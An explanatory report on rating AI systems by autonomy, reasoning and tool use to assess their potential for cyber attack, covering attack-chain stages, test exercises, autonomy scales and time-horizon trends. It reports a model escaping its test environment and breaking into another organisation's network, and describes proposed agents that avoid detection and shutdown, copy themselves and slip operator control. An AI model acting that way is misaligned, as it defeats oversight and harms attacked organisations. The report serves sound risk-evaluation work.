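# Rating AI systems by autonomy, reasoning and tool use to judge their potential for cyber attack

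## What is being rated, and why these three properties

Governments, AI companies and security firms rate AI systems by how much they could contribute to cyber attacks, which are deliberate attempts to break into, disrupt or steal from other people's computers. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code in response to instructions. Many of the ratings are based on three properties: autonomy (how far a system works without people), reasoning (how well it works through problems that are new to it) and tool use (how well it operates other software). Companies consult such ratings when deciding what safeguards a new model needs. Governments also want their own tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had finalised a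 voluntary framework for testing advanced American models.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

A model is the trained AI by itself. If someone asks it how to scan a network, it returns text, which may include a command, but does not run the command. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model. It gives the model instructions and data and carries out the actions the model specifies, such as sending an email or opening a web page, according to the Golden Gate Institute, a nonprofit that writes about the effects of AI. An agent is a model and its scaffold working together over many steps towards a goal. If asked to scan a network, an agent would run the command, read the output and use it to choose the next command.

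In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research and found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that only calls a search engine and one that pursues an objective for two days can both be called agents, though they need quite different tests.

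Evaluators also have to decide whether to grade the model alone or the system it runs in. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, describes the real unit of cyber risk as increasingly the whole system, or "model + harness + tools + autonomy". *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outside groups reportedly used scaffolds to draw greater cyber ability from some models than pre-release tests had measured. A grade therefore applies to a particular set-up, and saying only that a model "scores high on autonomy" leaves out much of what another tester would need to reproduce the result.

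### The stages of an attack, and the exercises that imitate them

An intrusion usually takes several stages, which together make up the attack chain. The best-known catalogue of them is ATT&CK, which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, a report that the Atlantic Council published in February 2024, condenses its 14 steps into five groups:

- **Reconnaissance:** the attacker gathers information about the target, for example the names and email addresses of its employees.
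- **Gaining access:** the attacker gets a first foothold, for example by logging in with a stolen password.
- **Privilege escalation and lateral movement:** the attacker acquires more powerful rights and reaches further machines, for example by going from a receptionist's laptop to the server that holds the payroll.
- **Impact:** the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as encrypting files and demanding a ransom.
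- **Evasion of defences:** the attacker hides the activity, for example by rewriting malicious code so that antivirus software does not recognise it.

Evasion can happen during all the other stages. Other lists divide the chain differently. Booz Allen Hamilton's, for example, has seven stages, including separate ones for establishing a stable foothold and obtaining credentials.

Testers cannot let an AI attack real companies, so they build exercises. The simplest is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained hacking puzzle that the player solves by recovering a hidden string of text, for example from a badly protected database. In the tests for RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, agents solved each CTF challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

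A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can attempt a whole multi-step attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research department. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and an older one failed every time.

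Some attacks need a zero-day, a software flaw that has no patch because those who could fix it don't know about it. The case most often cited in 2026 is the Hugging Face incident of July. According to Booz Allen Hamilton, an AI model under test discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

### How autonomy, reasoning and tool use came to the fore

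Early assessments dealt with systems simpler than agents. DFRLab, for example, treated language models mainly as aids to human hackers. It considered whether a model would help a novice or an expert at each stage of an attack. It found the clearest benefit in social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and in collecting publicly available information. The models of the day did not appear to outperform existing tools at finding software flaws.

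Autonomy has its own section because no stage of ATT&CK corresponds to it. The section describes two advantages an attacker would gain if a system could string stages together without a person. One operator could launch many processes at once, each adapting to its own target. Malware that chooses its own next step inside a victim's network would also have less need to contact an outside server for instructions, and defenders watch for that kind of traffic.

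Neither gain was within reach in early 2024, because agents failed too often. DFRLab cites an evaluation of 27 models inside an agent framework, in which the best, GPT-4, succeeded on 42 per cent of command-line tasks and 29 per cent of web-browsing tasks. Those rates might be good enough for reconnaissance, where a failure does little harm, but the chance of success falls sharply when an attack has several stages that must all succeed. If an attack needs five stages in a row, each succeeds 42 per cent of the time independently of the rest, and the agent cannot retry, the whole attack succeeds about 1.3 per cent of the time.

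DFRLab's description of how such agents operate includes all three properties. A language model does the reasoning by breaking the goal into steps and choosing the next one. The agent carries out that step with tools, such as a code interpreter or a search engine. It repeats this loop autonomously, without a person directing each step.

In late 2024, the Golden Gate Institute instead distinguished narrow technical skills from broad agentic skills. Narrow skills include finding a vulnerability in a program and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. These tasks have a definite goal and a clear test of success, and they require long chains of reasoning only at the highest levels. Broad skills include choosing whom to hold to ransom and laundering the proceeds. This work is open-ended, involves many forms of information, and has success criteria that are harder to define.

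The institute set out three levels for the broad skills. The lowest, "GPT-4", covers the best language models of 2024. The next is "Agentic AI", and the highest, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), is a system at least as capable as a typical human expert at most commonplace tasks, including learning new skills. A system can reach the middle level without being much more intelligent or knowledgeable than GPT-4, provided it can carry out a long series of goal-directed actions with reasonable reliability in a messy environment. On this view, an assessor could grade a system's intelligence separately from its ability to sustain a long task.

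In a May 2025 update, the institute judged that no agentic AI was yet capable enough to greatly affect cybersecurity. That judgement was soon out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work (recounted in Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*).

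The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) contrasts agents with older hacking software, which mostly ran through a fixed workflow and needed a person to update the rules when circumstances changed. An agent plans, calls tools over many steps, and revises its actions as results come in. Removing any of the three properties reduces this advantage. Without reasoning, the agent cannot revise its plan; without tools, it cannot carry the plan out; and without autonomy, the attack moves only as fast as the person supervising it.

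Test results gave evaluators another reason to look at these properties. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the top performers in both the CTF and the autonomous-attack experiments were models with enhanced reasoning, and that poor tool use was a "critical bottleneck" for the others. The 2026 edition again found a strong correlation between general reasoning and success in CTFs. It also found that agents mostly failed to debug their work or change course after hitting an error. Frontier agents have since improved at this. In the Zero Energy tests, AISI saw agents form hypotheses, design experiments to check them, and build or repair their own tools.

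The three properties recur across many rating schemes but do not come from any one standard. The closest published scheme is OCCULT, a framework from MITRE. As Cyber Security News describes it, OCCULT sorts tests by area of attack skill, by the model's role (from knowledge assistant to autonomous operator) and by reasoning power, but has no separate dimension for tools. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions of "agenticness", with autonomy as one of them and tool use included under interaction with the environment. Meta's threshold for large-scale fraud, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, combines the three properties as the ability to perform tasks autonomously that require multi-step planning and tool use. Some raters grade cyber skills instead. The security firm Irregular left general reasoning and planning out of the taxonomy in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* because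 they are not specific to hacking, but later made planning and orchestration one of six scored capabilities in *Introducing SOLVE+*. The US National Academies' rapid review, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), found no widely accepted framework for evaluating these capabilities.

### What a grade says

Graded levels of autonomy, reasoning or tool use usually form an ordinal scale, which means the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. In the Golden Gate Institute's levels, for example, agentic AI ranks above GPT-4 and AGI ranks above agentic AI, but the scheme does not imply that the two steps are equally large. Numbering the levels does not set the distances, because any increasing numbers keep the order. The average of the lowest and highest levels is 2 if the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, but 5.5 if they are numbered 1, 2 and 10. Some measures avoid this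 problem because they have real units. The time horizon, for example, expresses the length of task a system can complete in hours of human expert work.

People also use the same grade to talk about different things. One is ability, meaning what the system itself can do in a given set-up, and the Zero Energy result is about this. Another is uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the AI than without it. Measuring uplift requires human participants and a comparison group who work without the AI. AISI did not attempt this for Zero Energy. DFRLab did on a very small scale in June 2023, when four participants, three of whom had never written code, played online hacking games with the help of either ChatGPT or Google Search. ChatGPT helped novices produce working code and commands faster, but the novices were poorly equipped to notice when its answers were false.

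An AI system's ability and the uplift it gives users do not always change together. Novices and fairly technical users had failed some of the tasks in RAND's set even with help from 2025 chatbots. In 2026, agents solved every task with straightforward prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. A person who could not use a chatbot's advice may still be able to install an agent and tell it what to do.

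The third thing is expected harm. In its simplest form it is a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage per success

A weaker AI system can have a higher expected harm than a more capable one, as an invented example shows. If criminals use a very capable system ten times, with a 50 per cent success rate and $1 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $5 million. If they use a much weaker system 10,000 times, with a 1 per cent success rate and $100,000 of damage per success, it is $10 million. The number of attempts and the damage depend on who has access, what they want and how well their targets have prepared, which can't be measured by testing the AI alone. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes this case against relying on capability tests, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*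 (2025) assigns risk modelling the task of linking dangerous capabilities to actual harm. Company safety thresholds mix all three kinds of claim.

### The argument behind the ratings

Raters seldom write out in full the argument that leads from a grade to a conclusion about attacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives one of the more explicit versions, a pattern for arguing that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer starts with a risk model that specifies an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target, such as a non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then translates the ability this requires into specific tasks, picks CTFs or similar exercises to stand in for them, and explains why performance on the exercises indicates performance on the real tasks. The argument has four premises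 when generalised to ratings of autonomy, reasoning and tool use.

1. **The grades measure real abilities.** A system with a higher grade can in fact do more, and the testers have neither missed what it can do nor credited it with skill it lacks.
2. **Attacks depend on those abilities.** Working alone, reasoning through new problems and handling tools are what carry an attacker from one stage to the next. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to spell out the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires, and how capable the attacker is to begin with.
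3. **Test conditions resemble real targets.** What works in a CTF or on a range also works against a hospital or a bank, with its own software, its own staff and its own defences.
4. **Nothing else limits the attacker.** Once the AI supplies the abilities, no shortage of money, access, time or willingness stops the attack.

If all four premises hold, a higher rating means a greater threat. Which premises matter most depends on whether the rating is used to argue that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. A developer who wants to show that a low-rated model is safe does not need the fourth premise, since any further obstacle only makes an attack less likely. The developer does need a strict form of the first premise, because an ability that the testers overlooked would invalidate the argument, and needs the second to mean that attackers cannot succeed by some other route. Someone who argues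 that a high-rated model is dangerous relies on the third and fourth premises, that real targets are no harder than the test and that the attacker already has everything the AI does not provide.

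## Grades of autonomy

Raters use "autonomy" to mean either delegation, which is how much control people have handed over to a system, or unaided ability, which is how much the system can do without help. A system can rate high on either one and low on the other.

Suppose a company schedules a traditional vulnerability scanner to check 10,000 of its addresses every night. The scanner compares what it finds with a list of known flaws, and nobody watches it work. The company has delegated the task completely, but the scanner cannot find flaws missing from its list. The company also hires a security tester whose AI agent could take over the entire network in an afternoon. The tester has set the scaffold to wait for a person to approve each command. This agent is far more capable than the scanner, but almost nothing is delegated to it.

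Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy only by the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. In one of their examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs all day in the background without supervision, while an agent with many tools keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent is more autonomous by their definition.

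In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) uses a stricter definition from robotics, in which automation means carrying out predefined tasks without people and autonomy means adapting to situations that the designers did not program. By this standard, the nightly scanner is automated. An AI agent comes closer to autonomy because it can pick out the promising parts of a web application, write an exploit for them and interpret the result. Mayoral-Vilches worries that customers who mistake an automated tool for an autonomous one will stop supervising it when it still needs supervision.

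### Scales of delegation

The car industry grades self-driving vehicles on the six levels of a standard called SAE J3016. Mayoral-Vilches adapted these levels to penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No tools | A person does everything by hand | None in practice |
| 1. Manual tools | Software carries out commands, and a person makes every decision | Metasploit |
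| 2. LLM-assisted | A language model suggests plans and writes code, and a person carries them out | PentestGPT |
| 3. Semi-automated | The system plans, scans and exploits in well-defined scenarios, and a person handles edge cases, validation and fixes | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4. Cybersecurity AI | The system also works out fixes, and a person oversees it | CAI |
| 5. Autonomous | The system handles all tasks in all conditions without a person | None in 2025 |

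This scale combines how much people delegate to a system with what the system can do. Levels 4 and 5 cover the same four activities (planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating) and differ in whether a person still oversees them. Level 4 differs from Level 3 mainly by adding mitigation. That matters to a company choosing a security product, but an attacker has little reason to repair the victim's network, so a Level 3 system could be just as dangerous in an attack as a Level 4 one.

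Feng and colleagues built their scale around the role of the user, and it has five levels. Their own running example is an agent that researches an economics question. In a penetration test, the levels would look something like this:

- **Level 1, operator:** the tester plans the attack and asks the agent for help with particular steps, such as writing a scanning command.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** the tester attacks the web server while the agent attacks the mail server, and the tester can take over the agent's work at any time.
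- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent plans and runs the attack but asks for advice, for example on which of two footholds to pursue. The tester can send comments but may have no way to take direct control.
- **Level 4, approver:** the agent contacts the tester only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, such as running an exploit that might crash a server.
- **Level 5, observer:** the tester can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

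Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and environment the same across all five levels of their example, so the same agent could be at any level, depending on how its developer sets it up.

### One agent on both scales

XBOW is a commercial penetration-testing agent that topped a leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Its maker described it as fully autonomous and wrote that it "requires no human input". According to Mayoral-Vilches, XBOW could scan thousands of targets and launch exploits within hours, and it generated 1,060 findings. But the company's own security team reviewed the reports before submission to comply with the policy on automated tools.

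This matches Level 3 on the six-level scale, because the system scans and exploits by itself and people validate what it found. Mayoral-Vilches is less definite, placing "systems like XBOW and CAI" at Levels 3 to 4 but also arguing that a system that requires any human click can't be above Level 3. CAI is Mayoral-Vilches's own project, and the paper lists it at Level 4 even though a human supervisor oversees its choices. A rater without a product to rate might have treated the two systems more alike.

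XBOW fits Level 4, the second-highest grade on the five-level scale. The agent worked alone until it reached a consequential action, and a person then had to approve sending a report to another company. On the other scale, the same behavior is rated "semi-automated".

Neither grade shows how much XBOW needed its reviewers. The reviewers may have corrected many mistakes, or they may have approved nearly everything to satisfy the platform's rules. The share of reports they rejected would help settle this, and it would be a measure of XBOW's ability. XBOW's makers also built automated validators. For example, if the agent suspected that a web page would run an attacker's script, a validator opened the page in a browser to check whether it ran. Mayoral-Vilches dismisses these validators as scripted tests that make the automation stronger without proving autonomy. That is fair if autonomy means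 adapting to new situations, but a validator that replaces a human check does increase autonomy in the sense of delegation.

An approval step can also give users little real control. Feng and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", where users stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent proposes. A Level 4 agent that asks for approval 50 times an hour may in effect be a Level 5 agent. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, a January 2026 paper from the CAI project, describes a shift from AI-guided humans to human-guided AI, and adds that human intuition may not be enough to supervise systems that reason at superhuman speed.

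Level 5, the top of the six-level scale, was still empty in 2025, when Mayoral-Vilches called full autonomy "aspirational." By 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton had found that a leading model could carry out the whole attack chain against a real network by itself. This falls short of Level 5, which requires autonomy in all tasks and conditions, but it covers most of what an attacker would want from that level.

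### Why most attack agents get the top grade

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and graded the systems in them on a four-level scale of autonomy. Level 0 systems only make recommendations. Level 1 systems are copilots that assist a human operator. Level 2 systems carry out parts of a workflow but need approval at critical points, and Level 3 systems plan and execute whole tasks with little or no human intervention. Its comparison of systems covers 47 built only for attack and 35 built only for defence.

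| Level | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 39 | 5 |

The top level holds 83 per cent of the offensive systems and 14 per cent of the defensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues explain that their levels describe the authority a system has by design. A Level 1 copilot and a Level 3 agent can run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action, so the percentages do not show that AI is much better at attack than at defence.

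Much of the gap comes from where people use these systems. Researchers often run attack agents in sandboxes, closed test environments where a mistake harms nobody, and the field rewards agents that finish a task from end to end. Defensive agents work on networks that people depend on. Quarantining a healthy machine can interrupt a business, so developers keep a person in charge of such decisions.

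Skill varies a lot within the top level. One Level 3 system, HPTSA, uses a team of specialised agents to attack web applications through zero-days. It succeeds on 42 per cent of its targets when it gets five attempts at each. Removing the mechanism that coordinates the team, without adding a human supervisor, cut its success rate on a single attempt by a factor of 13.

An agent that works "end to end" can also cover only part of an attack, because it can reach Level 3 by working alone from the start to the end of a short exercise. Shahriar and colleagues counted 52 papers on systems that discover vulnerabilities and 50 on systems that exploit them. Only 13 dealt with what happens after the first break-in, 3 with getting stolen data out and 2 with keeping a lasting presence on the network.

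Graders do not always agree even about delegation. Shahriar and colleagues give VulnBot their highest grade, counting it among the systems that plan and execute multi-stage attacks autonomously. Mayoral-Vilches gives it Level 3 of 5 and says it needs people for edge cases and validation. PentestGPT is Level 2 on the six-level scale because a human has to carry out its suggestions, yet the survey cites it as an example of the trend towards full autonomy. A rating such as "Level 3" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the scale and the rater's reasons.

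The larger difficulty in judging attack potential is that an attacker can often choose the level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe one agent that can earn money by itself and another that can do so only after its user clicks to approve. The second agent would be rated safer in a test that counts only fully autonomous success, though in practice the risks are similar. Likewise, a criminal who runs a hacking agent on their own computer can click to approve its actions or rewrite the scaffold to remove the approval step.

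Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. An agent given a new tool or environment would need a new certificate. This could help companies understand how a supplier's agent will behave, but it would not restrain anyone who doesn't want a certificate.

Delegation still affects how much an attacker can do, because an operator who has to approve every command loses the advantage of scale that DFRLab described. That advantage also depends on the agent being able to work well without such approval.

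### A proposed top of the scale

In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Ee, Rosen and colleagues propose a top grade defined by both how much is delegated to the system and how able it is. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, would conduct multi-stage campaigns without meaningful human direction, at the level of today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers. It would sustain these campaigns for weeks or months against well-defended networks. The 2025 espionage campaign would not qualify, because people still did part of the work.

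Hacking skill would not be enough for this. Ee and colleagues list five tactics that such an agent would need to sustain itself:

- setting up and maintaining the computers and software it runs on
- coordinating many copies of itself
- obtaining money and computing power
- avoiding detection and shutdown
- adapting and improving over time

An agent could solve every CTF in a test suite and still be unable to rent a server under a false identity or notice that investigators had found one of its copies. An operator could take over some of these tasks, but Ee and colleagues point out that this makes the attack easier to trace to the operator, which gives even a state or a criminal group a reason to delegate more.

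They also consider a HACCA whose operators lose control of it. A scale that grades agents by how much their designers delegate to them doesn't cover this case, because the agent would be acting without permission. The model's escape in the Hugging Face incident was a limited example of this. The permissions a developer intends for a system this capable do not reliably predict how it will act.

### Measuring what a system can do alone

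Feng and colleagues suggest connecting delegation with ability through a method they call assisted evaluation. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent without human help. If the agent falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with a little help, such as approvals, then with advice, and then with closer collaboration. The agent's level is determined by the least help it needs to reach the pass mark.

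An agent might complete 55 per cent of tasks alone, 70 per cent with approvals and 85 per cent with advice. It would be at Level 3 if the pass mark were 80 per cent, but at Level 5 if the pass mark were 50 per cent. The method shows how much an agent depends on people, but the result depends heavily on the pass mark the tester chooses. Grading one agent can also take five rounds of testing.

A more common approach is to leave out the helper and ask how long a task the system can complete by itself. METR, a research non-profit, developed this measure, the time horizon, for software engineering. Testers assemble a set of tasks and work out how many minutes each would take a human expert. They run the AI on the tasks and record which ones it completes. They then fit a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

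P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log2 t)))

Raising a increases the chance of success at every task length, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. a − b·log2 t is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Doubling the task length t adds 1 to log2 t, so the log-odds fall by b. If b is 0.7, each doubling roughly halves the odds.

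At a 50 per cent chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. So a − b·log2 t = 0, and the 50 per cent horizon is:

t50 = 2^(a/b)

At an 80 per cent chance, the odds are 4 to 1. So a − b·log2 t = ln 4, and the 80 per cent horizon is:

t80 = 2^((a − ln 4)/b)

Dividing t80 by t50 cancels a and gives t80 = t50 × 2^(−ln 4/b). For a system with b = 0.7 and a 50 per cent horizon of 180 minutes, the multiplier is 2^(−1.386/0.7), or about 0.253, so the 80 per cent horizon is about 46 minutes. The same curve gives the system a 33 per cent chance of completing a six-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a twelve-hour one.

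A headline such as "three-hour horizon" thus means very little without the success rate. The gap between the two horizons also depends on b. With a 50 per cent horizon of 180 minutes, the 80 per cent horizon would be about 91 minutes if b were 1.4 and about 12 minutes if b were 0.35. An attacker who can retry after a failure may care most about the 50 per cent figure, while one whose first mistake will trigger an alarm needs much higher reliability.

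The hours refer to how long a task takes a person, and the AI may take more or less time. They are an imperfect guide to difficulty because, as AISI points out, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. They also don't isolate autonomy from reasoning or tool use. A task may take an expert three hours because it has many routine steps, because it needs one unusual insight, or because the tools are awkward. An improvement in reasoning or tool use could therefore lengthen the horizon just as much as an improvement in staying on course.

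### AISI's estimates, and where they ran out

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this method to self-contained tasks in skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It gave each model up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task and focused on the 80 per cent horizon, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

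AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. If the horizon is H now and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(m/d) after m months. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. At that rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR's data for software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months over about the same period.

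Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that AISI could no longer measure them properly. The longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks were estimated at eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and, with the token cap removed, on the sixth.

To locate a horizon, testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails, because the failures show where the success curve starts to fall and how steeply. If a model succeeds at nearly everything up to 12 hours, the data fit a curve that drops sharply at 15 hours about as well as one that falls gently over several weeks. The lower end of the estimate remains useful, but the data barely constrain the upper end. Without the token cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

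The suite covers only some of the skills that real attacks need, and its tasks have few of the complications of a live network, so these results do not show that the newest models can do almost any hacking task alone. AISI supplements the suite with two cyber ranges. Mythos Preview had completed both by May 2026, though neither had active defenders, and AISI is now building harder ranges with active defences. AISI's published doubling times describe progress up to early 2026, and it is unclear whether the two later models were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

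### The Lyptus study

Peters, a software engineer, made the first estimate of this kind for hacking, partly as a learning exercise. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) tested models on five sets of tasks that take experts from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50 per cent horizon of 6 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every 5 months. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) later acknowledged clear limitations, including that each model had only one attempt at each task.

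Grants for the follow-up work led to the creation of Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit. The new study used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, including CTF collections and real software vulnerabilities. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, the study covered 15 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The last two had 50 per cent horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

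The doubling time was 9.8 months across all the models and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. Only three of the 15 models came out before 2024, so the longer trend depends on very few early systems. The two newest leading models were above both trend lines, so the most recent doubling time may be shorter than 5.7 months.

Comparing the two studies shows that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. The best horizon rose from 6 minutes in mid-2025 to 3.2 hours in early 2026, which is five doublings in about eight months. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, it should have grown to only about 16 minutes. Some of the excess may be real progress, but a large part probably comes from changes in the tasks, the time estimates and the set-up. The two doubling times, 5 and 5.7 months, are much closer together. A test that understates every model's horizon by a factor of ten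 would still give the same doubling time.

The study also included GLM-5, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. It was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. Because that lag equals the doubling time, its horizon was about half as long as expected from the closed-model trend at the same date. The person running such a model can remove any approval step, so the lag in ability may be the main difference between its users and those with access to frontier models.

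### How much the token budget matters

Lyptus gave the models 2 million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising the budget to 10 million moved GPT-5.3 Codex from a horizon of 3.1 hours to one of 10.5 hours. The effect is easier to judge as a number of doublings:

log2(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 1.76 doublings

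1.76 × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months

Giving an existing model five times as many tokens raised its measured horizon about as much as ten months of progress on the trend. Part of the increase could be luck if the larger budget went only to tasks the model had already failed, because some failures could become successes by chance while the earlier successes were not retested. The increase is still too large to ignore when comparing horizons from different testers.

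AISI and Irregular found the same pattern in their tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens, in which models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget passed 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Older models gained less from extra tokens because they tended to lose track of their work or get stuck. Models from November 2025 onwards could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

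Testing models with a fixed token budget can understate how fast they are improving. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap so that it can compare models over time, but if newer models benefit more from extra tokens, the cap limits them more than it limits older ones. Researchers at Lyptus also think they are underestimating the rate of progress.

Testers have practical reasons for keeping budgets low. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, one attempt at each of Lyptus's 291 tasks would cost about $2,900 per model. Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, the page for one of the grants behind the study, puts the whole project's spending on model access at about $10,000. But an attacker with one valuable target can easily justify spending $60 on a single long attempt if success is worth thousands of dollars.

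Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost no attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls, then eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The low point is roughly where a cost-conscious attacker would stop. A developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous has to consider larger budgets, since some attackers will pay for the best result they can get.

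### From hours to months

Ee and colleagues used time-horizon trends to estimate when a HACCA might become feasible. Assuming that task lengths kept doubling every seven or eight months, they considered 2028 to 2030 a reasonable guess.

The Lyptus figures allow a rough check if a month of full-time expert work, about 170 hours, stands in for a sustained campaign. The 50 per cent horizon was 3.2 hours in early 2026 and would have to double about 5.7 times to reach 170 hours. That would take 46 months, until the end of 2029, at AISI's older doubling time of 8 months, or 33 months, until late 2028, at Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours with a larger budget, and starting from that figure with the 5.7-month doubling time moves the date to early 2028.

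These dates are probably more useful for showing how sensitive the forecast is than as predictions. Changing the token budget alone moves the result by ten months. The calculation also extrapolates from tasks of a few hours to work that lasts a month. Long campaigns bring problems that short tasks do not, such as defenders who notice the intrusion and change the network. None of the test suites behind the trend measures whether an agent can pay for its own computers or survive an attempt to shut it down. An agent might reach a 170-hour horizon on hacking tasks without those abilities, or it might become useful to criminals long before then because a human partner supplies them.

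## Grades of reasoning ability

Raters judging attack potential can define reasoning as the ability to form and test hypotheses about an unfamiliar system, plan several steps ahead and recover when something fails. Suppose an agent is trying to get into a web application, and the login page takes slightly longer to reject some usernames than others. One agent might ignore the delay, while another might guess that the server checks the password only when the username exists, and test this by comparing a known username with an invented one. If the guess is right, the agent can find out which accounts exist and plan its next steps around them. Otherwise, it has to notice the mistake and try something else.

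Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes hacking as a loop of observation, hypothesis and testing, which the models of late 2025 could not sustain through a realistic intrusion. Over thousands of interactions, they drifted from the goal, lost track of what they had already tried, and failed to change course at dead ends. They were much better at individual steps, usually writing correct commands and reading logs well, but they struggled to work out what to test next when an approach failed.

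### Knowledge and the "reasoning model" label

A model can know a lot about cyber attacks and still reason badly about them. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested both abilities for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same on SecBench, a large set of security questions (90.5 and 91.0 per cent). But Llama solved only 3 of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 10. Knowledge does help with reasoning, because an agent that has read about login delays will think of the explanation for one sooner. Knowledge and reasoning are therefore hard to separate on any exercise whose solution is on the internet.

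"Reasoning model" is a product label for a model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers. Some models let the user switch this "thinking" on and off. The label is a poor substitute for a grade of reasoning ability. In the Shanghai tests, GPT-4o, which lacks the label, solved 7 CTFs, while QwQ-32B, which has it, solved 4. The thinking setting can also be misleading, because a model may have another way to work through problems when it is off. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it turned thinking off but gave the model a "think" tool for use between actions.

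### Signs of a low, middle or high grade

The grades in this table are illustrative and do not come from a published standard. They express the definition as behaviour a tester could look for in an agent's logs.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Runs standard commands in a fixed order and ignores odd results | Explains an odd result and tests the explanation, if the flaw is of a familiar type | Designs experiments to learn how an undocumented system works |
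| Planning | Picks each step without regard to the goal | Follows a plan through several steps on one machine | Combines findings from several machines and keeps to the goal for hours |
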